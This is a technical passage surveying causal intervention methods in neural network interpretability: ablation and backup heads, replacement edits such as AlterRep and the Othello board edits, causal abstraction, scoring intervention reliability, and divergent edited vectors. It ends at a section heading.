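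Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran an experiment on the name movers that closely matches Halpern's test. On average, GPT-2 small scored the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one. Removing the three main name movers reduced this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads again but froze the backups at their outputs from the undamaged network, the margin fell by a further 0.57 points.

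Freezing the backups therefore showed that the main heads mattered about three times as much as the first removal suggested. This doesn't show that GPT-2 would have failed without them, because the remaining margin would be about 1.7, and the model would still have scored the right name higher on average.

These backups were already contributing 0.57 before the removal, so they were not fully dormant. Removing a component does not change the weights, so each later component follows the same rule as before. A backup's response could stay flat until the main signal disappears, or it could vary steadily with that signal all along. An ordinary removal can't distinguish these possibilities because it tests only one strength of the signal.

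Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength gradually in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues set the signal from these neurons to a dose λ. At λ = 1 the neurons behaved normally, at 0 they did not distinguish true from false, and at −1 they carried the opposite value. The contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

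E(λ) = b + γλ

Suppose b = 0.5 and γ = −1. In the undamaged network, the component contributes −0.5, which works against the right answer. With the signal removed, it contributes +0.5. A removal experiment would record a one-point rescue, although the component followed the same linear rule in both cases.

Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed such a line, all with negative slopes. This agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the main heads. These results are good evidence that some apparent backups are active all along, but most of the evidence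 comes from a single true-or-false task and from components chosen because their weights linked them to words for truth and falsity.

Layers also oppose each other in undamaged networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's opposition to it. Removing a layer from such a model would also remove some of the opposition to it, so the output would change less than expected. GPT-2 was not one of the five families, so this can't explain the backups for its name movers.

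### Removing several parts together

If performance survives a single removal, the output did not depend on the removed information when the rest of the network was free to respond. This is only weak evidence that the network was not using the information. The evidence is stronger when there are fewer places where the network could hold another copy. For example, Elazar and colleagues deleted information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer without harming its predictions, and any copy still available to the final step had to be in the same vector.

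Joint removal can show that the network needed at least one of several parts. In GPT-2 small, removing the main name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. It is hard to know which parts to remove together, since even twenty components have more than a million possible combinations. Mueller suggests removing a known cause first and then looking for parts that have become important. Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small and ranked all the remaining heads. Their ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the undamaged network. They also prove that any method that tests parts one at a time, without first removing the main ones, can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Their method was much less accurate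 in twelve further tests, where its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did.

Mueller also recommends the reverse experiment, which adds the information to a component that lacks it and checks whether the behaviour appears. This would detect each of two active copies, but it would also detect a dormant backup, so it shows that a copy is sufficient for the behaviour, not that it produced the behaviour in the original network. Replacing a component's value can also reveal a contribution that deletion misses. Suppose two components each add 1 to the score for "waves", and the network chooses "waves" whenever the total is positive. Deleting one leaves a total of 1, so the network still chooses "waves". Replacing its value with −1.5 makes the total −0.5 and changes the verb. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026)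 constructs networks in which any single replacement changes the decision but no single deletion does, even though they have no repair mechanism.

Joint removal, like any large edit, needs a control of the same size. Its result can also depend on the removal method. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reached completely different conclusions about the same neurons depending on whether they were set to zero or given values from other inputs. It also found that more than one group of neurons could be sufficient for the same behaviour, so finding one such group does not rule out others.

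Most of these experiments removed heads, layers or neurons along with all the information they carried, but the original claim is about a single property. Deleting one property at every layer, as Belrose and colleagues did with parts of speech, comes closer to testing that claim and doesn't require knowing where the copies are. If the network then fails, and the edits left everything else intact, it needed the property somewhere, though we still don't know which copy it relied on. If the network still succeeds, either it didn't need the property or the edits missed a copy, perhaps one that linear probes cannot read.

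## Replacement experiments and matching a network to an algorithm

Many kinds of damage can make a network do worse, so removal experiments depend heavily on their controls. A replacement experiment tests a more specific prediction. The researcher changes an activation vector to carry a different value of the property and predicts which wrong answer the network will give.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

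In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should be "is", because its subject is "the skater". "The officers love" is a relative clause describing the skater. Someone who took the missing verb to be part of that clause would make it agree with "the officers" and choose "are". In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tried to cause this error in BERT.

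The method, AlterRep, begins like INLP, with linear probes that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. In this study, the probes supplied eight directions. INLP would delete the part of the vector along each direction, but AlterRep keeps all eight parts, gives them the same sign and multiplies them by four. Suppose positive numbers mean "inside", and a vector extends 0.5 along one direction and −0.2 along another. Editing the vector toward "inside" changes these values to 2 and 0.8, and editing it toward "outside" changes them to −2 and −0.8. The rest of the vector stays the same, but the enlarged parts may put the edited vector outside the range the network normally produces.

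Ravfogel and colleagues trained the probes on sentences in the past tense, so that the directions would not encode whether a verb was singular or plural. They also used the same words inside and outside relative clauses, such as "the book" in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

They then edited the vector for the missing verb, one layer at a time, and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". Before the edit, the wrong verb's share of the two verbs' combined probability was 8% on average. The "inside" edit raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7 of 12. The "outside" edit lowered it by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error, but BERT usually had the clause right already. On sentences where BERT had first preferred the wrong verb, the same edit lowered the share by up to 16 points. Some of that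 improvement may come from the choice of sentences, since almost any change to the vector will tend to help where BERT started out wrong.

The edits should not have changed BERT's choice of verb in other sentences. In "The officers that love the skaters ___ nice", both nouns are plural, so the verb is "are" wherever the clause ends. The edits had no significant effect on such sentences, or on sentences without a relative clause. Edits using ten random sets of directions produced only very small changes, which did not follow the predicted pattern. General damage would be unlikely to have such selective effects, so this is good evidence that BERT uses clause boundaries to choose the verb. The edits showed this only in the middle layers, although probes could read the boundaries from every layer.

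The study is weaker evidence that BERT would have failed. Adding 14 points to 8% gives the wrong verb an average probability of 22%, so it can have been the more likely verb in at most 44% of the sentences. In the rest, BERT would still have chosen correctly even though this vector carried the wrong value. The later layers could still use the vectors of other words, or information about clause boundaries that a linear edit doesn't change.

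### Editing a game board

One set of replacement experiments used a network that plays the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million randomly generated games, each written as a list of the squares played. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. On new games, the network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A version trained without any game that began with one particular opening move did almost as well, so the network had not just memorised games.

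A small nonlinear probe predicted from the network's vectors whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. To change a square from white to black, Li and colleagues adjusted the vector in small steps until the probe classified the square as black. They did this at a middle layer and at every layer after it, because otherwise the later layers would have continued to use the original board.

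If the changed board has, say, nine legal moves, the network's nine highest-scoring moves should now be those nine. Li and colleagues counted each illegal move among them, and each legal move missing from them, as an error. Measured against the changed boards, the network averaged 2.68 errors before the edits and 0.12 after. On another thousand boards, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

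Random damage would almost never produce the legal moves of one particular board, and the network could not have learned the unreachable boards from its training games. Li and colleagues had also trained the probe only to read the board, without using the network's moves, so the edit's success was not built in. For these reasons, the result is much stronger than a shift in probability between two verbs.

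Linear probes never got their error rates below 20%, so Li and colleagues thought the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network records each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the earlier probes had tested for the wrong property. This way of recording discs makes sense because the same rules apply to both players. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" reached about 75%. Nanda and colleagues also changed a disc's recorded owner by adding a single vector at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A similar edit that erased a disc cut it from 2.73 to 0.02.

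Researchers with only the linear probe for black and white might have concluded that the network made little use of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, a 2025 paper, extended the search to several other language models using only probes.

The edits install a false board, so they don't show how the network would play with no board. It might still do reasonably well late in the game. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the network has a shortcut. For example, it might combine the fact that a square is empty with something about its neighbours. Yet when they edited the board in this part of the game, errors against the new board still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The represented board therefore controls the moves even when the network may have another way to find them.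 A removal experiment could have missed this if the network had used the shortcut instead.

### Copying a value from another input

A researcher can also replace a value without a probe. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input and copies part of its internal state into a run on a different input. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) used this method on networks that read a sequence and then repeat it. Suppose a network reads "X d Y c" in the first run and "b 4 a 1" in the second. If we copy whatever represents the first and third symbols from the second run into the first run, the network should output "b d a c", a sequence it read in neither run.

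The comparison is informative only if the copy should change the output, because otherwise a network that ignored the copied vector would pass. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which compared BERT's handling of logical inferences with an explicit algorithm, therefore counted only pairs of inputs for which the copy changed the algorithm's answer.

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, applied the method to open language models with 7 to 70 billion weights: Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt gave labelled examples and asked for the label of a new one. In one task, the label showed whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts used the labels "true" and "false", while others used unrelated words, such as "cat" for true and "dog" for false. Tao and colleagues suspected that the models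 first work out the answer and then translate it into the prompt's labels.

To test this, they took the last vector of a prompt that the model would answer with "true" and copied it into a prompt that the model would answer with "dog". If the vector carries the answer independently of the labels, the model should now answer the second prompt with "cat", a word that neither prompt would produce on its own. In Gemma-7B, copying at layers 18 to 20 produced the predicted word at least 70% of the time with nearly every set of labels. Copying at earlier layers usually left the answer as "dog", and copying at later layers increasingly produced "true", as if the model had already translated the answer into a label. The other models showed the same general pattern at their own depths.

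Harding objects that copying from another input assumes that the network represented that input correctly. Suppose we want to install the value "plural", so we copy a vector from a sentence about "the men". If BERT had misrepresented that subject as singular, we would install "singular" without knowing it. The verb would stay the same, and we might conclude that BERT doesn't use the subject's number.

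Researchers can reduce this problem by copying only from inputs that the network handled correctly. Tao and colleagues partly did this by mostly restricting their experiments to settings where the model was more than 70% accurate. But the problem remains, because a network can misrepresent the property and still reach the right answer another way. This matters most in correction experiments, where the researcher has to be sure of installing the true value. AlterRep avoids the problem by specifying the value directly, but its results depend on whether the probes found the right directions.

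Copying a whole vector also brings along everything else in it, including which word it came from. A researcher interested in one property has to copy only part of the vector. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write this operation as

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The rows of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged. The formula keeps the original vector except along the directions in Q, where it uses the values from the other input. For example, if Q has the single row (0.6, 0.8), the vector (1, 3) has a component of 3 in that direction and (5, −1) has a component of 2.2. Replacing the first vector's component with the second's gives (0.52, 2.36), which also has a component of 2.2 in that direction.

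### Matching a network to an algorithm

Tao and colleagues could predict "cat" because they had in mind an algorithm that works out the answer and then translates it. Geiger and colleagues, who described the circuit for comparing shapes and faces, also set out what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. They use causal abstraction, a mapping between a network and a simpler algorithm under which interventions on the two have matching effects. We can intervene on the network, let it run and translate its final state into the algorithm's terms. Or we can translate the intervention first, apply it to the algorithm and let the algorithm run. If the mapping is a causal abstraction, both methods give the same result.

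The circuit outputs 1, for "yes", when its variable for matching shapes (B1) equals its variable for matching faces (B2). The earlier example, with matching shapes and two smiling faces, corresponds to the inputs (0, 0, 1, 1). Forcing B2 to 0 in that example wrongly changed the output from 1 to 0.

A small network adapted from Geiger and colleagues' example does the same job without any unit for B1 or B2. For inputs x₁ to x₄, two of its units compute max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). They are equal, both 0, when the faces match, and otherwise one of them is 1. Another two units do the same for the shapes. If a is the sum of the two units for the shapes and b is the sum for the faces, the rest of the network computes

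y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

When a and b are both 0 or both 1, y is 0, which we read as "yes". When they differ, y is 0.01, which we read as "no".

We can also run the network on the inputs (0, 0, 1, 1) and copy in the values of the two units for the faces from a run on (0, 0, 1, 0). This makes b = 1 while a stays at 0, so y becomes 0.01 and the network answers "no". Forcing B2 to 0 in the circuit has the same effect. If the network and the circuit match under every such intervention, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network.

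The pair of units then meets Harding's three conditions for representing whether the faces match. It carries the information, because the two units are equal exactly when the faces match. The network uses this information, as the copy shows. And the pair can misrepresent, because after the copy it is in the state for different faces even though the faces match, and the network answers wrongly.

That mistake happened only because someone interfered with the network. Without interference, a network that fits a correct algorithm perfectly never makes a mistake. A network can misrepresent something in ordinary operation only if it fits the algorithm closely but not perfectly, like the earlier network that treats one particular pair of different faces as matching. But a second algorithm that includes this exception would fit that network perfectly, and judged by that algorithm, the network misrepresents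 nothing.

So claiming misrepresentation means giving priority to the algorithm that fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest a possible justification for this besides simplicity and better predictions. The larger system that contains the network might tend to correct its wrong answers, which would make the original circuit the ideal that the network moves towards. A network that is still being trained might meet this condition. If the weights are fixed, the justification would have to come from the network's past training or from what the researcher wants to explain.

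### Every network, every algorithm

Trained networks rarely have separate units for each variable. Researchers who trained a network on the shapes-and-faces task could not match groups of units to B1 and B2, but they found a match after rotating the activation vectors using a method called distributed alignment search. The method adjusts a rotation until copying certain rotated coordinates from one input's activations to another's produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually measure its success by the percentage of copies that produce the predicted output on inputs not used in the search.

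Unlike the probes in the Othello experiments, this search uses the network's outputs to find any edit that produces the results the algorithm predicts. Allowing only rotations limits the search's ability to find a spurious match, but the risk grows if more complicated mappings are allowed.

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the mapping makes a comparison that we then attribute to the circuit. A second circuit has a variable D1 that equals 1 when the shapes match, and a variable D2 that works out the final answer from all four inputs in one step. The output copies D2. Nothing in this circuit compares the faces on their own. But the faces match exactly when D1 = D2, so we can define B2 as the result of comparing D1 with D2 and say that the second circuit implements the first. To force this B2 to 0, we have to look at D1 and set D2 to the opposite value. With the inputs (0, 0, 1,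 1), D1 is 1, so we set D2 to 0. The output changes to 0 as predicted, but only because we wrote the new answer into D2.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this problem is general. If the mapping can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, every network implements every algorithm for its task, provided five conditions hold. It must be possible to list the inputs, as it is for text. Different inputs must give different activation vectors at every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some vector that leads to it. The network must be large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into it in the right order. Finally, the network must solve the task.

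The proof constructs the mapping using detailed knowledge of the network, which Sutter and colleagues compare to extreme overfitting. Roughly, every input has its own vector, so the mapping can use the vector to identify the input and look up the values of the algorithm's variables. Each output also has some vector that leads to it, so after any copy the mapping can select a vector that gives the required answer.

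Unlike the theorem, the experiments also covered networks that could not do the task. On the shapes-and-faces task, a flexible nonlinear mapping achieved more than 80% success with a network whose weights were random. Sutter and colleagues then gave the Pythia language models the name task that others had studied in GPT-2 small. The algorithm works out the order of the names and then chooses one. The two smallest models never learned this task. Nonlinear mappings matched untrained models of every size to the algorithm perfectly, even though these models had learned nothing.

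A successful match may therefore show nothing about what a network represents. We could say that an untrained model represents the order of the names, and that its output changes as predicted when we change the represented order, even though the model has no ability that this representation could explain.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem decades ago, arguing that implementing a computation is trivial on a loose enough definition. David Chalmers replied that a system's parts must also have the same causal structure as the computation. According to the theorem, even that requirement excludes almost nothing unless we restrict the mapping.

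The obvious restriction is to allow only linear mappings. In the experiment with names, these came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and their success during training roughly followed the model's. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't formally justify preferring linear mappings. Such mappings sometimes did better at the task than the model, so they may be learning part of it themselves. A linear restriction would also exclude some real representations. The networks that Csordás and colleagues studied store a symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's size, and no rotation can separate the two.

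### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it undermines explanation. On their view, a network does implement an algorithm under a contrived mapping, because the mapping lets us control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But the implementation may explain very little. We usually see only a small sample of what a network does, and a good explanation should help us predict how it will behave on other inputs or after more training.

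Their example is a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child does this by following the circuit's algorithm, and can tell up from down, we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. The state that represented "same expression" should now represent "same direction". If the child fails with the arrows, the state never represented sameness in general. Yetman makes a related objection that Harding's definition ties a representation to one task, which makes the attribution less general and so less explanatory.

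Huang and colleagues tested whether a match between network and algorithm has this predictive value. They used Meta's eight-billion-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. In one, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. They used a linear search on ordinary prompts to locate the algorithm's variables in the model's vectors. Then they made changes to the prompts that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and tried to predict which new prompts the model would get right.

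Huang and colleagues' best method copies the located part of the vector from a new prompt into runs on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the outputs change as they should under the algorithm, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is right. They scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

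| Test | Copying the algorithm's variable | Probe for correctness on the last vector | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, ordinary prompts | 0.907 | 0.955 | 0.793 |
| Prices, new currency format | 0.856 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
| Names, ordinary prompts | 0.999 | 0.822 | 0.935 |
| Names, new language | 0.997 | 0.607 | 0.767 |

On ordinary price prompts, the probe did better than the algorithm-based method. When the currency format changed, the probe was only slightly better than guessing, while the algorithm-based method lost about five points. Across ten such changes, copying the variable gave the best predictions in eight, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

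This supports Geiger and colleagues' reply, but Huang and colleagues used only linear mappings, so they did not show that contrived mappings predict badly. Sutter and colleagues provide some evidence that such mappings do. They fitted a nonlinear mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. Its success rate was low, apparently because it had learned how to handle particular names. But the same kind of mapping had succeeded on new sentences with familiar names. A test on new inputs therefore excludes contrived mappings only if those inputs differ in a relevant way from the ones used to fit the mapping.

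A variable can strongly affect the output and still predict success poorly. Huang and colleagues found such variables in the early layers, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. Their method also had only a small advantage on a broad multiple-choice exam, where the questions share little beyond their format and nobody knows much of the algorithm. Moreover, these tests compare different inputs. If the model tends to fail on prompts where it doesn't represent the price correctly, this does not prove that the missing representation caused the failures, because those prompts may also be harder in other ways.

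We also can't use prediction to tell which of two algorithms a network follows if both solve the task. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. All six give the right answer for every list, so we can't tell from a network's answers which one it follows. But when Sun and Toneva built a hundred networks for each algorithm, the activations differed. On a scale where 1 means the activations don't distinguish two algorithms, pairs of sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

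To decide whether a network sorts or counts, a researcher has to predict what it will do after an intervention. If it sorts, changing one entry of the sorted list inside the network should change the answer in a way the researcher would not expect if it counted. In the strongest version of the test, the researcher fits a linear or otherwise restricted mapping on one set of inputs, predicts the results of interventions on clearly different inputs, and repeats the procedure on an untrained network to see how much of the success comes from the mapping.

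## Checking that only the intended property changed

The experiments so far rely on the assumption that an edit changed the property it targeted and little else. Harding's conditions on interventions state this assumption explicitly, but most of the studies checked it only indirectly, for example by deleting random directions. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well it holds for six editing methods.

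### Scoring an edit

The measurements rely on validation probes, which are trained on different sentences from the ones used to build the edit, and never on edited vectors. One probe reads the target property, and another reads a property that should stay the same.

Completeness measures how close the first probe's prediction comes to the intended result. For a replacement, it is

c = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

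where P̂ is the prediction after the edit and P* gives the new value a probability of 1. The distance δ is the total variation distance. When a property has two values, this is just the difference between the probabilities that P̂ and P* give to one of them. For a removal, P* gives all k values the same probability, and the formula becomes c = 1 − (k/(k − 1))·δ(P̂, P*), so that scores still run from 0 to 1.

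Selectivity measures how little the second probe's prediction moves:

s = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before)/m

Here m is the largest possible change from the original prediction. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness c and selectivity s, 2cs/(c + s). An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to 0.

Suppose we edit BERT's vector for the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" to make the subject plural. After the edit, the probe for the subject's number gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The probe for the number of "children" gave "plural" a probability of 0.8 before the edit and 0.6 after it. This is a change of 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is 2 × 0.9 × 0.75/1.65, or about 0.82. If the aim had been to remove information about the subject's number,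 the same prediction of 0.9 would give a completeness of 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

An incomplete edit leaves information that the network can still use, so a property it relies on may look unused. If the edit is unselective, a property the network ignores may look used, because the edit also damages other things the network needs. A researcher who finds no effect should therefore worry mainly about completeness, and one who finds a large effect mainly about selectivity, but the combined score does not separate the two.

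### Six methods on BERT

Canby and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia in which BERT had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, and the other property was the number of a distracting noun just before the verb, like "children" above, which doesn't affect the correct form. They trained the validation probes on sentences in which the two numbers were independent, because otherwise a probe for one could partly rely on the other. In BERT's last layer, these probes predicted the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4%.

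Two of the six methods remove information, and the other four replace it. INLP deletes the directions that linear probes find, while RLACE searches for a set of directions whose deletion does the most harm to any linear probe. AlterRep reuses INLP's probes but pushes the vector towards the chosen value. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack train a nonlinear probe and then make small changes to the vector until the probe predicts the chosen value, much as Li and colleagues did with the Othello network. The table gives the scores in the last layer, with each method at the strength that made it most reliable.

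| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

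No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. The two removal methods came last in nearly every layer. The change at layer 10 may occur because BERT encodes number less linearly in its earlier layers.

AlterRep and INLP give very different results even though they use the same probes. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that after the edit, the validation probe still assigned one of the two values a probability of about 0.83 on average. Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is the idea of removal itself. Every real subject has a grammatical number, so the validation probe was never trained on a vector without one, and its output for such a vector may be arbitrary.

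The scoring may also be somewhat unfair to removal, because about 70% of the subjects were singular. A probe that gave every edited vector a 70% chance of being singular would yield a completeness of only 0.60. Canby and colleagues defend the even split as the target, arguing that neither BERT nor the probe was trained on edited vectors and so neither would have learned to predict that proportion for them. In any case, INLP and RLACE scored far below 0.60.

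Canby and colleagues also measured how the last-layer edits affected BERT's choice of verb, which was correct 98.62% of the time before editing. At most strengths, AlterRep reduced this accuracy almost to zero, so BERT would have chosen the wrong verb in nearly every sentence if the edited vector had carried the opposite grammatical number. More reliable edits generally had larger effects on accuracy, which the researchers take as support for their scores. But most of that trend came from completeness, and the nonlinear methods reduced accuracy most at strengths where their selectivity had already fallen. A large effect on the output is therefore weak evidence that an edit changed only the intended property.

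The framework doesn't depend on BERT. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same three scores to LLaMA and Pythia-70M.

### Damage to correlated properties

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argued that removal experiments can give false positives. They proved that a probe may rely on a correlated property even when the target property's features alone would allow perfect accuracy. This happens because training favours a wide gap between classes, which a correlated feature can widen.

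Suppose the first number in a vector encodes a person's gender and the second their profession, and a network predicts the profession from the sign of the second number alone. The vectors for two women are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those for two men are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first number separates the genders, with the nearest vectors at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe along the direction (1, 1)/√2 also separates them, but its nearest vectors are 1.41 away, so training selects it.

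Deleting that direction turns the women's vectors into (0, 0) and (2, −2) and the men's into (0, 0) and (−2, 2). The network never used gender, but it can no longer predict the profession of two of the four people. The number it reads is also now lower on average for women than for men, so the deletion has made its output depend on gender. A random-direction control would probably miss this mistake, because a random direction in a long vector is unlikely to overlap much with profession.

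Kumar and colleagues tested for this with classifiers that had no reason to use the property, because each was trained only on examples with a single value of it. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". INLP should not have affected this classifier's accuracy, but accuracy fell to the level of guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP. It did not when they were independent. On two tasks with Twitter data, correlation reduced accuracy to below 60%.

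Stopping earlier did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues checked this on artificial text, where they could change the property directly. At the point where accuracy first dropped, with labels that agreed 80% of the time, changing the property now moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The edit itself had created the kind of dependence that the experiment was supposed to detect.

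Canby and colleagues reply that critics had demonstrated such problems only when the goal was to remove a property so thoroughly that nobody could retrain the network to use it. Causal probing is meant to identify what an existing network already uses. But this reply doesn't apply to Kumar and colleagues' main INLP tests, which kept the classifier's weights fixed. Canby and colleagues give a better answer when they say that the critics had studied only linear removal and that replacement may work better.

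Their results also suggest that damage to correlated properties can be moderate. INLP had the highest selectivity of the six methods, even though they built the edits from data that kept the natural correlation between the two nouns. But that correlation was mild. Among test sentences with a distracting noun, that noun was plural in roughly 14% of those with a singular subject and 29% of those with a plural subject.

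Kumar and colleagues' tests also suggest applying the same edit, as a control, to a network known not to use the property. If performance falls there too, the fall in the original network is only weak evidence that it uses the property.

### Vectors the network never produces

An edit can also create a vector unlike any the network computes from a real input. If a network's vectors fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Copying the first number of one into the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that copying single numbers will eventually do this for almost any shape except a box lined up with the axes. It also shows that three common methods produced divergent vectors in practice: adding the difference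 between two class averages, rewriting vectors with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of distributed alignment search.

Divergence is harmless to many claims if the later layers ignore the unusual part of the vector. The danger is that it may activate a hidden pathway, a route to the output that stays inactive on real inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with a vector (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) and three units:

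u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the units and assigns the input to class A if the total is positive. The natural vectors for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 through u₁ and 0.5 through u₂. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and both score 0. The third unit is 0 in all four cases.

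To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B vector then becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Its score is 0.5, so the network assigns it to class A as predicted, but the whole score comes from u₃, a unit that plays no part in recognising real members of class A. Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for experiments on refusal. If an edit makes a model refuse requests, this is evidence of the edit's effect under the tested conditions, but it does not show that the edit acts through the model's own mechanism for refusing.

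Hidden pathways can cause failures too. In an extended version of the example, u₃ also feeds a third class, so the same edit gives class A in some contexts and the third class in others. Removing a property may produce an unfamiliar vector that disrupts the later layers, which makes the property look used when it wasn't. A property that was used can also look unused, if a hidden pathway happens to supply the right answer after the removal cuts off the usual one.

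To reduce the divergence between edited and natural vectors, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the search for directions. The penalty grows with the distance between the edited vector and the average of natural vectors that have the intended values. In a language model with seven billion weights, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing the share of copies that produced the predicted output. In an artificial task, a version of the penalty limited to the relevant directions lowered a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. The directions found with this version also worked better on classes left out of the search.

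Grant and colleagues acknowledge that hidden pathways can remain even when divergence is reduced. In their small network, the penalty would also pull edits towards the average of the two natural class A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). That average scores 0, so the network does not assign it to class A. A researcher could then find no effect and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the information. Averages are safer targets when the vectors for one value form a single compact group. If the vectors lie along a curve, an edit may need to follow the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that moving vectors in a straight line gave predictions far from the intended ones, while following the curve gave much closer predictions.

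Some researchers now check for divergence after editing. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared edited vectors in Google's Gemma 3 with the originals and found cosine similarities above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. But most pairs of unedited vectors had a similarity above 0.997, so the measure mostly reflects what all the vectors share and could miss a small but important departure. The same study had better evidence: edits at different positions in the text moved the vectors by comparable amounts, but the effect on the output was specific to one position.

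The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags edited vectors that lie far from the normal range. It labels them "pernicious" if they also change the output by at least a tenth of the original difference between two responses. This is a useful warning, but we can't tell from the size of an effect which route produced it, so an edit that worked through the network's usual route could get the same label.

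### The subspace illusion

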